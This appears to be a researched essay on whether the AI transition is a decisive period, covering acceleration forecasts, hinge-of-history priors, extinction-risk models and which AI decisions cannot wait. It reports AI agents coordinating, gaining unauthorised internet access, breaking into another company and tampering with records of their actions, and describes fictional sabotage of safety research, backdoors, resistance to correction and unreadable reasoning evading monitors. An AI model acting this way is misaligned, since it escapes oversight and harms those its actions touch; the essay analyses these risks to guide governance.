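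Faster technological progress is dangerous because some things, including human thought, don't speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, the same history would take less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem with another comparison, in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A president serving a four-year term would have to deal with four years of new technology in less than five months' worth of normal waking time.

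"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" bases its forecast of a century of progress in a decade on the growth of research effort. The compute available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and AI becomes about ten times as efficient to run, so the amount of AI that can be run grows about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The paper estimates that a century of progress in ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human research effort, which is about ten-millionfold in a decade. That would exceed the requirement even if slow experiments raised it to 10,000-fold.

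MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not if companies keep scaling AI without an agreement to slow down. They accept that drug trials and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics or computer science, but say the average across fields could still reach a century's worth. But the average is a poor guide to how many hard decisions people would face, because a hundred years of progress in pure mathematics might raise fewer of them than ten years of progress in weapons.

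Uneven progress could also favour attackers over defenders. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Cyber attacks and defences could keep pace with each other more easily, since both consist mostly of software.

The argument depends most on the claim that institutions will remain slow. Even a threefold speedup could overwhelm slow institutions, while faster ones might cope with a tenfold speedup. Governments can move quickly in an emergency, as they did when they authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the outbreak. AI advisers might help them act quickly more often. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such advisers to help significantly, but think human brains and fixed political schedules would still limit how fast people could make good decisions.

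### Shrinking leverage

AI companies and governments still need people, which gives those people some control over how they use AI.

1. Much of people's power over companies, governments and AI comes from being hard to replace.
2. AI will make them easier to replace.
3. People who have lost this power will struggle to get it back.

Therefore, people have a better chance of winning lasting controls on AI, and a share of the power it brings, before that happens.

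In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon AI contract after thousands of its employees protested. Such protests work only while a company can't easily do without its staff. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, May 2026) estimated at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. A company with such AI could continue its research even if every protesting researcher left.

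Oversight could weaken for a similar reason. Researchers who no longer do the work themselves have fewer opportunities to notice problems, and may lose the skill to fix them. The joint paper describes a failure that has already happened at OpenAI, which had set about 1,200 AI agents to work separately on security tests. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. In 2026, people could still discover such behaviour and stop work in response. They found out what the agents had done, and Stan reports that OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models.

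A company can also lose its leverage to a rival. Christiano argues that if China stole a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, American companies would no longer be able to slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

Agreements to share power are easier to reach while nobody knows who will win. A company with four equal rivals has a reason to accept such an agreement because it probably won't finish first. If it wins, it has much less reason to keep negotiating. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these agreements are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion.

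The argument's most disputable premise is that people's power depends on being hard to replace. Pensioners keep their votes and incomes although few employers need them, because the law protects them. But the law depends on police officers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse illegal orders. If AI did their jobs, people's legal rights would depend on the AI's training. The loss of leverage is therefore more worrying in armies, police forces and AI companies than in ordinary jobs, where people could lose their wages and still have the vote.

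### Path dependence

The last argument relies least on superintelligence being near.

1. People are now choosing the first designs, rules and customs for advanced AI.
2. Later AI and institutions will build on these choices, which will make them costly to change.
3. People can already tell that some of the options are better than others.

Therefore, a modest effort now could achieve more than a much larger effort later.

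MacAskill and Moorhouse compare AI agents with the early internet. Computers still communicate using standards from the 1970s, and Section 230, a 1996 American law, still shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Few people have worked out equivalent rules for AI agents, such as those for deciding who pays for the damage an agent causes or for tracing an agent to its owner.

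The moral status of AI could become another such case. Nobody knows whether AI can be conscious, but companies that own it have a financial reason to train it to deny having feelings, whether or not it has them. If whole industries come to depend on owning AI, giving it any rights will become more expensive.

AI can also pass on its own flaws, as the misaligned Agent-4 does in *AI 2027* when it designs its successor. People might have to find such a flaw before they build several generations of AI on top of it.

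The argument depends mostly on the premise that early choices will last, which is in tension with the forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade. If technology moved ten times as fast as usual, a rule would be as dated after six years as a 60-year-old rule is today. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty shows that some rules survive that much change, but it has lasted partly because nobody has yet had much to gain by claiming land on the Moon. Early choices about AI are more likely to last if they determine who controls it or which goals it pursues, because the people or systems put in charge would have the motive and the means to preserve those choices.

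## Why do others doubt that any one period is decisive?

The philosopher Derek Parfit claimed that people now "live during the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. He offered hardly any argument for this. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) made the claim precise enough to assess and concluded that it is probably false. This was five years before he and Moorhouse wrote about a century of progress in a decade.

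### MacAskill's low prior

MacAskill measures the influence of a time by how much good a person could expect to do then by spending a given amount of money or effort directly, rather than investing it for later. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do, and could have kept him out of politics, had great influence in this sense even if they did nothing. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of later history did not have great influence, because they had no way of knowing they could.

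He chose this definition to help people who care about the distant future decide whether to give their money away now. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. People who wait could therefore do far more good, unless the present offers opportunities that won't come again.

A prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence for it. Suppose that any of 10,000 centuries could be the most influential, and that nothing yet favours one over another. The prior for this century is then 1 in 10,000. Evidence changes it by a standard rule:

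odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

Even odds that this century is the most influential would require evidence about 10,000 times more likely if it is than if it isn't. MacAskill notes that statisticians regard a ratio of 100 as decisive, but here it would raise the probability only to about 1%. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3. The case for this century consists mostly of informal arguments about events that haven't happened yet, and he sees no reason to give them much more weight than a good trial.

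In his own calculation, he counts people instead of centuries and gets a far lower prior. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, a trillion trillion people could live in the future. The prior that someone alive today is among the million most influential people is then one in a million trillion, which is about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet people rightly believe their eyes when someone lays the cards out. But if the cards came out in perfect order, they would suspect that nobody had shuffled the pack. MacAskill thinks that people who seem to live at the most important moment in history should be just as suspicious of their own reasoning. Suppose that only one century in 10,000 is decisive. If thinkers in 5% of the other centuries convinced themselves that theirs was the decisive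 one, thinkers in about 500 centuries would be wrong.

One of his examples is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states quickly, saying this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example is ambiguous because Qin did unite China in 221 BC, and although the dynasty fell within twenty years, China had emperors until 1912.

### Other ways to set the prior

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill includes humanity's long survival in the claim he is testing. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. If people knew that MacAskill's version was true, they would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

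Allowing for extinction changes the prior a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that there are 10,000 centuries to come. Someone might average the two lengths, get about 9,000 centuries, and conclude that the prior is 1 in 9,000. Mogensen shows that the right method is to find the prior for each possible future and then average those:

(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 1/10,000) ≈ 0.1

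The prior is now about 10%, so evidence that is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would be enough for even odds. Almost all of that 10% comes from futures in which this century is the most influential one left because no others follow it. Those are the futures that people would most want to prevent, though counting them may look like a trick. The calculation doesn't show that people can prevent them, and as MacAskill says, a high risk that nobody could reduce would be no reason to act now.

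Ord suggested a prior that favours early times. He proposed using a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption about a chance whose size is unknown. One way to apply it is to suppose that every century has the same unknown chance of settling humanity's future, and that none of the n centuries so far has done so. The chance that the next one will is:

1 ÷ (2 × (n + 1))

Humanity is roughly 2,000 centuries old, which gives a prior of about 1 in 4,000. Unlike MacAskill's prior, this one doesn't shrink as the expected future gets longer.

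MacAskill replies that the answer depends too much on what one counts. Counting from the spread of farming, about 100 centuries ago, gives 1 in 200 instead. The same prior would have misled the first humans, who would have had to give a 99% chance that the decisive century would come within the next 2,000 centuries. He adds that nobody would use such a prior for the funniest person in history, so it is odd to use one for the most influential. But the two cases differ, because an early tyrant could deprive later people of influence, while an early comedian can't stop later people from being funnier. MacAskill accepts that earlier people may well have more influence, but thinks the reasons for this should count as evidence, not as part of the prior.

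He also considers a narrower claim that compares the present only with the next 1,000 years, because people can't reliably pass on resources for much longer than that.

| Assumption | Prior for this century | How much likelier the evidence must be for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 centuries, all equally likely | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 times |
| The same, with a 10% chance that this century is the last | 1 in 10 | 9 times |
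| Early times favoured, counting from the first humans | 1 in 4,000 | 4,000 times |
| Early times favoured, counting from the spread of farming | 1 in 200 | 200 times |
| Only the next ten centuries count | 1 in 10 | 9 times |

These rows don't all test the same claim, but they show how much the results depend on the set-up. The last row is most useful to someone deciding whether to act now or later, because influence people may have in a million years doesn't affect that decision. MacAskill still doubts the narrower claim, because most of the reasons for thinking the present is special, such as fast growth and life on a single planet, could apply equally well to the next few centuries.

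### Will later people know better?

MacAskill's other argument is that influence has been rising. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that straw turned into mice, and regarded slavery as natural. Such a person could have helped the distant future more by leaving their money to people alive today. People in 2200 will probably know much more about science and ethics than anyone does now, so the same reasoning favours leaving money to them.

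Mogensen points out that this argument relies on people today being unusually influential compared with everyone before them. About 100 billion people have lived, so MacAskill's method gives a prior of at most 1 in 100,000 that a given person alive today is among the million most influential so far. If a few facts about witches and slavery can overcome such a low prior, evidence about AI might overcome one too.

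Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent winning people over to impartial altruism as investment, but seems to count other lasting changes in values as direct spending. Whether influence has risen depends partly on where one draws that line.

Later people can use their better knowledge only if they still have power. MacAskill leaves the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in out of his measure of influence and treats it as a separate drawback of waiting. That drawback could be large. Suppose money earns 5% a year, and each year there is a 10% chance that extinction or lock-in makes it useless. After ten years, $100 would have an expected value of $57 (100 × 1.05¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰). Waiting would then make sense only if people could do about 1.8 times as much good with each dollar then as they can now. So someone could agree with MacAskill that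 the most influential people are yet to be born and still have good reason to act now.

In 2020, MacAskill thought the best argument for the present being unusually influential was the speed of technological progress. If a few inventions determine humanity's future, people are more likely to reach one of them while they are inventing things quickly. The world economy can't keep growing at its present rate for even 10,000 years, so if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within this 10,000-year stretch. Dividing that 10% equally among 100 centuries gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance, ten times the original prior, but the argument gave him no reason to pick this century over the next.

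His later work with Moorhouse gives such a reason. If AI compresses a century of technology into a decade, the period of fast change has a much sharper peak, which may be near. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses "windows of opportunity that close early", which are hard to reconcile with a general policy of saving for later centuries. It doesn't follow that this is the most influential time ever, but a period can be decisive without being the most influential.

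### Thorstad's model

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different challenge in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). Many people who consider the present decisive believe that humanity faces a high existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of its potential. Thorstad shows that, contrary to intuition, a higher risk often does not make the present more important.

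He starts with a simple model, which he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives is worth v, every century has the same risk r, and the only catastrophe is extinction. The expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The whole future is worth only 4v, the value of four centuries, if the risk in each century is 20%, but 999v if the risk is 0.1%.

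Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival gives them this century, worth v, and everything after it, worth v(1 − r) ÷ r, which adds up to v ÷ r. The gain is therefore:

(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

When the risk is high, people have more danger to remove but a shorter future to save. These two effects exactly offset each other, so the value of reducing the risk doesn't depend on how high it is.

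For example, if the risk is 20% and people cut it by a tenth, to 18%, their chance of survival rises by two percentage points. Survival is worth 5v, where v is the value of one century, so they gain 0.1v. Removing this century's risk completely would gain them only v.

Reducing this century's risk is worth much more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v + 999v, or 1,000v, so cutting the risk by two percentage points is worth 20v. That is 200 times as much as when the risk stays at 20% forever. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk stays at 20% for different lengths of time.

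| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

A later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person should do a great deal to survive it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be wiser to enjoy the time they have.

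Changing other assumptions doesn't make reducing risk much more valuable if the risk stays high. If each century is worth more than the last, reducing risk becomes more valuable, but mainly when the risk is already low. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would gain only about 0.56 times the value of one century if the risk started at 20% per century.

A constant high risk of extinction would also weaken the argument from lock-in. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out each century, it has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of lasting another 5,000 years, so hardly any choice made now could matter for that long. The claim that the stakes are enormous therefore depends on the risk falling soon and staying low.

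### Would superintelligence end the danger?

Thorstad examines three reasons why the danger might fall and finds none of them strong enough. The first is Sagan's and Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad considers how much particular virtues would help. If all countries acted as one, for example, each would consider everyone's safety instead of only its own citizens'. But this would give a country with 5% of the world's people at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk, far less than the change the argument requires.

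A 2020 economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a better reason for doubt. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. But the model assumes that consumption causes the risk, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, when in practice each country would rather leave the expense to others.

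The remaining reason is that people might settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would defeat an AI able to take over the Earth.

He explicitly leaves aside the reason that matters most here, which is that AI itself could end the danger. A superintelligence that shared people's goals might detect a new disease before it spread, or prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival. Exact copies of it could keep doing so for a very long time.

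But superintelligence could also invent new weapons, and several superintelligences might fight one another. One system or ruler might reduce the risk of extinction by controlling everyone, but that control could itself be another kind of existential catastrophe. Meeting the standard would also require protection that lasts far longer than any institution has existed, because at a risk of 0.1% per century, humanity would survive for about 100,000 years on average.

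Nobody has good evidence that superintelligence would achieve this, but the model doesn't require confidence that it would. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. The gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth is:

(0.1 × 20v) + (0.9 × 0.1v) ≈ 2.1v

That is about twenty times the gain if there were no hope of safety. Thorstad's argument therefore works best against people who think the danger will almost certainly continue. It also doesn't address the reasons that concern people alive now. If the catastrophe came within their lifetimes, lowering a 20% risk to 18% would save about 160 million of the world's eight billion people on average. Thorstad accepts that benefits to the living might justify some of this work.

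### A normal technology

MacAskill and Thorstad's arguments would apply to almost any technology. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor base their argument on how people have adopted earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world, but slowly enough for people to stay in control.

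Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes society. Researchers invent it, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Factory owners needed about forty years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because they had to redesign their factories first. If AI spreads in the same way, people will have many chances to notice and correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that keeping control "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs" (quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*). They would rather make society resilient enough to cope with accidents and misuse however AI develops.

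In reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* gives examples of very fast adoption. In one 2024 study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of programmers, 62% used it for coding. These figures show that people try AI quickly, but not that they reorganise their work around it. A firm in which most lawyers use a chatbot may still take on the same cases and charge for them in the same way.

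The history of electricity is a weaker guide to what happens inside AI companies. They can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for customers or regulators. If the decisive choices concern which goals an AI has or who commands it, a few companies and governments could make them before the rest of the economy has changed much.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with Kokotajlo and his colleagues for the magazine *Asterisk* about what they agreed on. Both sides expected AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI, which is roughly AI that can do nearly everything people can. They thought strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future, though it might not arrive this decade. They also thought that alignment was unsolved and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. They wanted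 AI companies to be more open and governments to get better at tracking what those companies do. They agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

The two groups therefore disagree more about whether such AI is coming soon than about whether it would make a period decisive. Their agreement on policy is more useful than their agreement about the future, because governments can adopt the measures both groups support without first deciding when such AI will arrive.

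### Losing influence by degrees

Gradual change may be no safer. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. It extends the worry that people will become easy to replace, from companies and armies to whole economies, governments and cultures.

Each step could seem sensible to whoever takes it. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have. A government comes to depend more on taxes from AI companies than from wages, so it listens more to the companies. The companies use their money to influence laws and the media, which makes the next step easier. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could become irreversible even if each AI did roughly what its owner asked.

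There might be no decisive moment if people lose influence gradually. Suppose, for illustration, that they lose 5% of their remaining influence every year. They would have about half of it left after 14 years and a fifth after 31 years, but no year would look like a turning point. Nobody would cast a final vote like the committee's in *AI 2027*, and opponents would have no single event to organise against.

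This is a good objection to waiting for a dramatic warning, but a weaker objection to calling the whole period decisive. In the example, people would find it much easier to change course in the second year than in the thirtieth, and what they did over those decades could still determine what came afterwards. Voters may also stop the process while they still have political power.

### Is the intelligence explosion the wrong subject?

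Smith complains that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about recursive self-improvement and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. In November 2026 he wrote that he was increasingly sceptical that this was the right discussion.

In an earlier essay on his blog, *Noahpinion*, Smith suggested one reason why an intelligence explosion might matter less than people expect. He argued that AI was already smarter than people by any ordinary standard, yet most people still went to work, looked at their phones and collected their pay. He took seriously the AI researcher François Chollet's conjecture that becoming more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, in that further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly spherical. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections,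 because elections depend so much on chance.

Smith still expects AI to change the world, for reasons that don't require it to be far cleverer than any person. Companies can run as many copies of it as their computers can handle. It could also learn skills that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines, and according to Smith no one there can fully explain how, because the process relies on many small tricks known to different employees. AI that recorded their work through sensors might learn those tricks and improve on them.

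If Smith is right, people who watch only for an intelligence explosion could miss much of what matters. But AI might be dangerous even without an explosion. AI soldiers, for example, would have to be obedient, but not cleverer than people. Smith's argument against an explosion therefore doesn't show that the choices around it are unimportant.

In February 2026, Smith had given a gloomier reason to doubt that people's choices are decisive. He wrote in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026) that AI had put humanity's destiny mostly "out of our hands". His pet rabbit had just bitten his finger by accident, and he reflected that a tiger would have killed him. The comparison with animals leaves out that people are still deciding what kind of AI to build. Companies choose how to train it and what to connect it to, and governments can limit both.

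Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics and governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, thinks that people are worrying about the wrong things. In *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*, Bryson (2026) wrote in September that AI would not take off within six months, but that in that time the United States would hold a congressional election, and wars and the climate crisis would continue. She also pointed to inequality so extreme that governments struggle to regulate corporations. She wrote that superintelligence began with writing, if it means a great increase in what people can do together. She regards the urgent problems as failures of governance and thinks "AI" is a poor name for them.

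Bryson called her post a rant and gave little argument for her prediction about AI. Two months later, METR's report on Anthropic made a rapid acceleration harder to dismiss. But she was right that other events compete for attention and can matter as much. They may even determine what happens with AI, since election winners will appoint the people who regulate it, and a war would make governments less willing to limit it.

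### The harms of urgency

Saying that little time is left to act can itself be dangerous. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies the collapse of societies, warned in the BBC Future article *Are we living at the "hinge of history"?* (Fisher, 2020) that states have often responded to threats with draconian measures, and that "the greater the threat the more severe the emergency powers". Some researchers have suggested that preventing catastrophic technologies may require constant surveillance of everyone on Earth. A government with that power could use it against its opponents, and so create the permanent tyranny that others hope to prevent.

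Urgency can also speed up the race to superintelligent AI. A company or country that believes the next few years will settle everything has a strong reason to build it first. Li Si used similar reasoning when he urged his ruler to attack before the ruler's rivals could unite. The same belief can therefore support a treaty to slow AI down or a rush to build it. If people repeatedly hear that a decisive period is about to end, and nothing obvious happens, they may also ignore a later warning that is correct.

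MIRI replies that if AI companies are building something likely to cause human extinction, governments should respond rapidly, especially since the speed of AI progress has already caught them and the public unprepared. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks governments can always take their time, but it doesn't answer Kemp, because governments can still pass bad laws in response to a real danger.

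Preparation makes panic less likely. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of its new surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but the US Congress made most of them permanent in 2006. Legislators who write emergency powers before an emergency have more time to decide who may use them, which courts will supervise them and what must happen before anyone can renew them.

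Governments can also begin with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small. Requiring AI companies to report how much of their research they have automated gives the state far less power over citizens than universal surveillance, and it would help show whether stronger measures are necessary. Drastic emergency measures need a much stronger case, since a mistaken one may be as hard to reverse as the outcome it was meant to prevent.

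## Which decisions must come before superintelligence, and which can wait?

Governments and companies can't settle everything before superintelligence arrives, and they may not need to. An aligned superintelligence could help with many problems that now look very hard. If it is misaligned, it may take over, and the other problems will hardly matter. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that many problems can wait but some can't. They are replying to some people who conclude that alignment is the only thing worth working on beforehand.

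The search for new medicines can mostly wait. If AI searches 100 times as fast from 2030 as people do now, a year of human searching today would save the AI less than four days. Patients who need treatment before 2030 would still benefit from that year's work, but it would make almost no difference to medicine in 2040.

### The deferral test

To decide whether a problem can wait, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three questions:

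1. Will the problem arise before aligned superintelligence can help with it?
2. Will the best chance to solve it pass before then, even if the problem itself comes later?
3. Can choices made now change when that help arrives, who gets it or how good it is?

A "yes" to any of them is a reason to start early.

People could use AI to seize power well before anyone builds superintelligence. A president or company head already has staff, money and authority, so AI of intermediate ability might be enough to complete a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect this danger to arise earlier than the danger of AI taking over on its own. A later superintelligence could hardly restore the old balance of power, because the people who had seized power would control it.

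Other problems come late but depend on early choices. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later. New institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. People also need time to learn, because a minister who first hears of an intelligence explosion while it is happening will struggle to judge even excellent advice.

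Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries have equal chances of reaching superintelligence first, and the winner would take everything. Each values a share of the world's resources by its square root, so every extra bit matters less than the last. Without a deal, each expects a value of 0.5. If they agree that the winner will keep 80% and give the loser 20%, each expects:

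(0.5 × √0.8) + (0.5 × √0.2) ≈ 0.67

Both countries should accept the deal. But once one country has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it, while honouring the deal is worth only 0.89. The deal is therefore worth making early only if something will force the winner to honour it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such enforcement is very hard to arrange, though they think AI might help.

Choices made now can also improve the help people get from AI. Researchers can collect data and write clear questions for later AI to work on. Governments can change their purchasing and secrecy rules, which in 2025 made it difficult for American and British civil servants in sensitive posts to use the best models. If technology advances ten times as fast as usual, getting good advice three months sooner is like getting it two and a half years sooner at the usual pace.

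Almost any problem passes this last part of the test, since someone could always collect data that would help an AI solve it. This part is therefore more useful for deciding how to prepare than for ranking problems by urgency, which the other two questions do better.

| Problem | Does it arise before AI can solve it? | Does the best chance pass early? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding new medicines | Only for today's patients | No | Most of the work can wait |
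| Nanotechnology | Probably not | Probably not | A few people should become experts |
| AI that distorts public debate | Yes | Perhaps, if people stop trusting good advice | Start now |
| A coup that relies on AI | Yes | Yes, once likely winners know who they are | Start now |
| Settlement of other star systems | No | Yes, if early claims set a precedent | Agree now to delay it |

The last row shows that people can sometimes postpone a problem until superintelligent AI can help with it. Countries could agree, at least for a time, that nobody may send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide approval. They could later use superintelligent advice to decide who may settle where.

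### Six decisions

Writers on the transition period often name the same decisions. The table leaves out how fast companies should develop AI.

| Decision | Who makes it | When it falls due | What makes it hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goals and character AI has | AI companies | Before AI does most of the work of training its successors | Later models may inherit the same traits |
| How much AI labour goes to safety research | AI companies | While AI is useful for research but too weak to take over | Nobody can recover lost months |
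| How well companies protect their models and secrets | AI companies and security agencies | Before companies have models that would be very dangerous in a thief's hands | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Who may command the most capable AI | Company boards, legislatures and heads of government | Before AI replaces soldiers, officials and researchers | Whoever is in command can block changes |
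| How people treat AI that may have interests | AI companies at first, then legislatures and courts | Before industries depend on owning such AI | Owners would lose money, or AI would lose rights |
| Who may claim resources in space | Governments | Before large-scale mining or settlement begins | The first to arrive may be able to keep what they take |

AI companies make or help make most of these decisions, and they can change many of their own policies in weeks. Decisions that need a law or an agreement between countries take much longer.

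### What goals and character should AI have?

AI companies write documents, often called model specifications, that describe how their models should behave. The hard part is deciding what AI should do in rare, high-stakes situations. For example, a company might train an AI to obey both the US Constitution and the president. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how sure the AI must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

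Suppose a military AI is meant to refuse illegal orders, and one order in 1,000 is illegal. The AI recognises 99% of illegal orders but also mistakes 1% of legal orders for illegal ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it correctly refuses 99 and wrongly refuses 999, so about nine in ten refusals are mistakes. If it refuses only when it is more confident, it refuses fewer legal orders but carries out more illegal ones. An army might accept many mistaken refusals to fire on a crowd, but few while it is under attack, so a single confidence threshold is unlikely to suit every order.

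A good specification could make AI refuse to help with a power grab even if the law allowed it. It could also discourage AI from flattering leaders and telling them only what they already believe. If countries could verify that a rival's AI followed its specification, they would have a better idea of how threatening that AI was.

However, an AI that refuses orders it considers wrong might also refuse to let its developers correct it. A company could try to train AI to refuse some tasks but never resist correction or shutdown. That distinction might not hold in a superintelligence, and making it hold is itself an alignment problem. Deciding what AI should value is useless if nobody can give it those values, but being able to control AI isn't enough either, because a perfectly obedient AI could help its owner do terrible things.

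### How much AI labour should go to safety?

AI that can do research can work on making AI safer as well as more capable. In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two competing feedback loops. Better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, but it also helps people align models, evaluate risks and restrain dangerous development. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is good enough to strengthen safety greatly while people can still prevent it from taking over.

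The decision has to be made in that period because AI is of little use before it and people may not be able to trust AI after it. Suppose a company's AI does as much work as 10,000 researchers, with 500 of them on safety. If the company switches to an even split, safety labour rises tenfold, from 500 to 5,000, while capabilities labour falls only from 9,500 to 5,000. Under the square-root formula that Cotra used, and with no change in the compute for experiments, safety research would go about 3.2 times as fast and capabilities research would slow by about 27%.

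A company that spends little on safety could therefore gain a lot of safety research for a moderate loss of speed. But this calculation is based on the assumption that AI is equally useful for safety and capabilities research. Companies can test a new training method by measuring the model's scores, but a proposed way to align superintelligence may look convincing and still fail. People would have to check AI's safety research carefully, and a misaligned AI might sabotage it, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Extra AI labour would then help less than calculated unless companies also got better at checking its work.

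Companies can also give up other safety advantages. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Nikola Jurkovic, 2026) mentions keeping a model's chain of thought readable. People can monitor this text, in which the model reasons before it answers, for signs of bad intentions. A company might get a more capable model by letting it reason in a form nobody can read. If its rivals did the same, returning to readable reasoning would mean accepting a worse product.

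### Should companies guard their models and secrets?

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model, remove its safeguards and train it for new purposes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that if AI with expert skill at hacking or virology spreads widely, rogue actors will find it easier to cause a catastrophe. Securing the weights also matters for the other decisions, because carefully specifying how a model should behave does little good if a thief can retrain it to behave differently.

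Because model weights are such large files, companies can slow their theft by limiting outgoing network traffic. A model with two trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. At 100 megabits a second, a thief would need about two days to copy it out. At one megabit a second, the same theft would take about six months, giving the company far more time to notice. This limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so companies also need to vet staff and control access to their buildings.

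Research secrets are much harder to protect. The idea behind a better training method may fit in an email, and researchers remember it when they change jobs. Rivals may also discover it themselves.

Some people would rather publish such ideas. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Openness would let outsiders check the research and make it harder for one company to gain control. But the plan also delays superintelligence until 2040. Without that delay, publishing every discovery would speed up all the racing companies and could help people who want to misuse AI.

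Work on protecting AI models from theft has to start early because hiring security staff and rebuilding computer systems takes time. A company that waits until its model is clearly dangerous may have a copy stolen before its defences are ready, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

### Who may command the most capable AI?

Decisions about command include who can give AI orders, who can change its goals and who can see what others have asked it to do. An insider might add a hidden instruction, or backdoor, that makes a military AI obey one person in a crisis. Rules that require several people to approve changes, and that require records nobody can erase, would make this harder. Legislatures would need to pass such rules while they still had the power to enforce them.

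The people in office when superintelligence arrives may matter as much as the rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that political terms last for years and that companies can take months to replace a chief executive. Jurkovic considers early 2028 a plausible median for the arrival of superintelligence. If it arrives then, American voters have already chosen the president and Congress who will be in office. Anyone who wanted different leadership by then would have to influence current officials or the boards of AI companies.

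MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that AI researchers form a union while companies still need them, and refuse to work for any company or government that crosses agreed limits.

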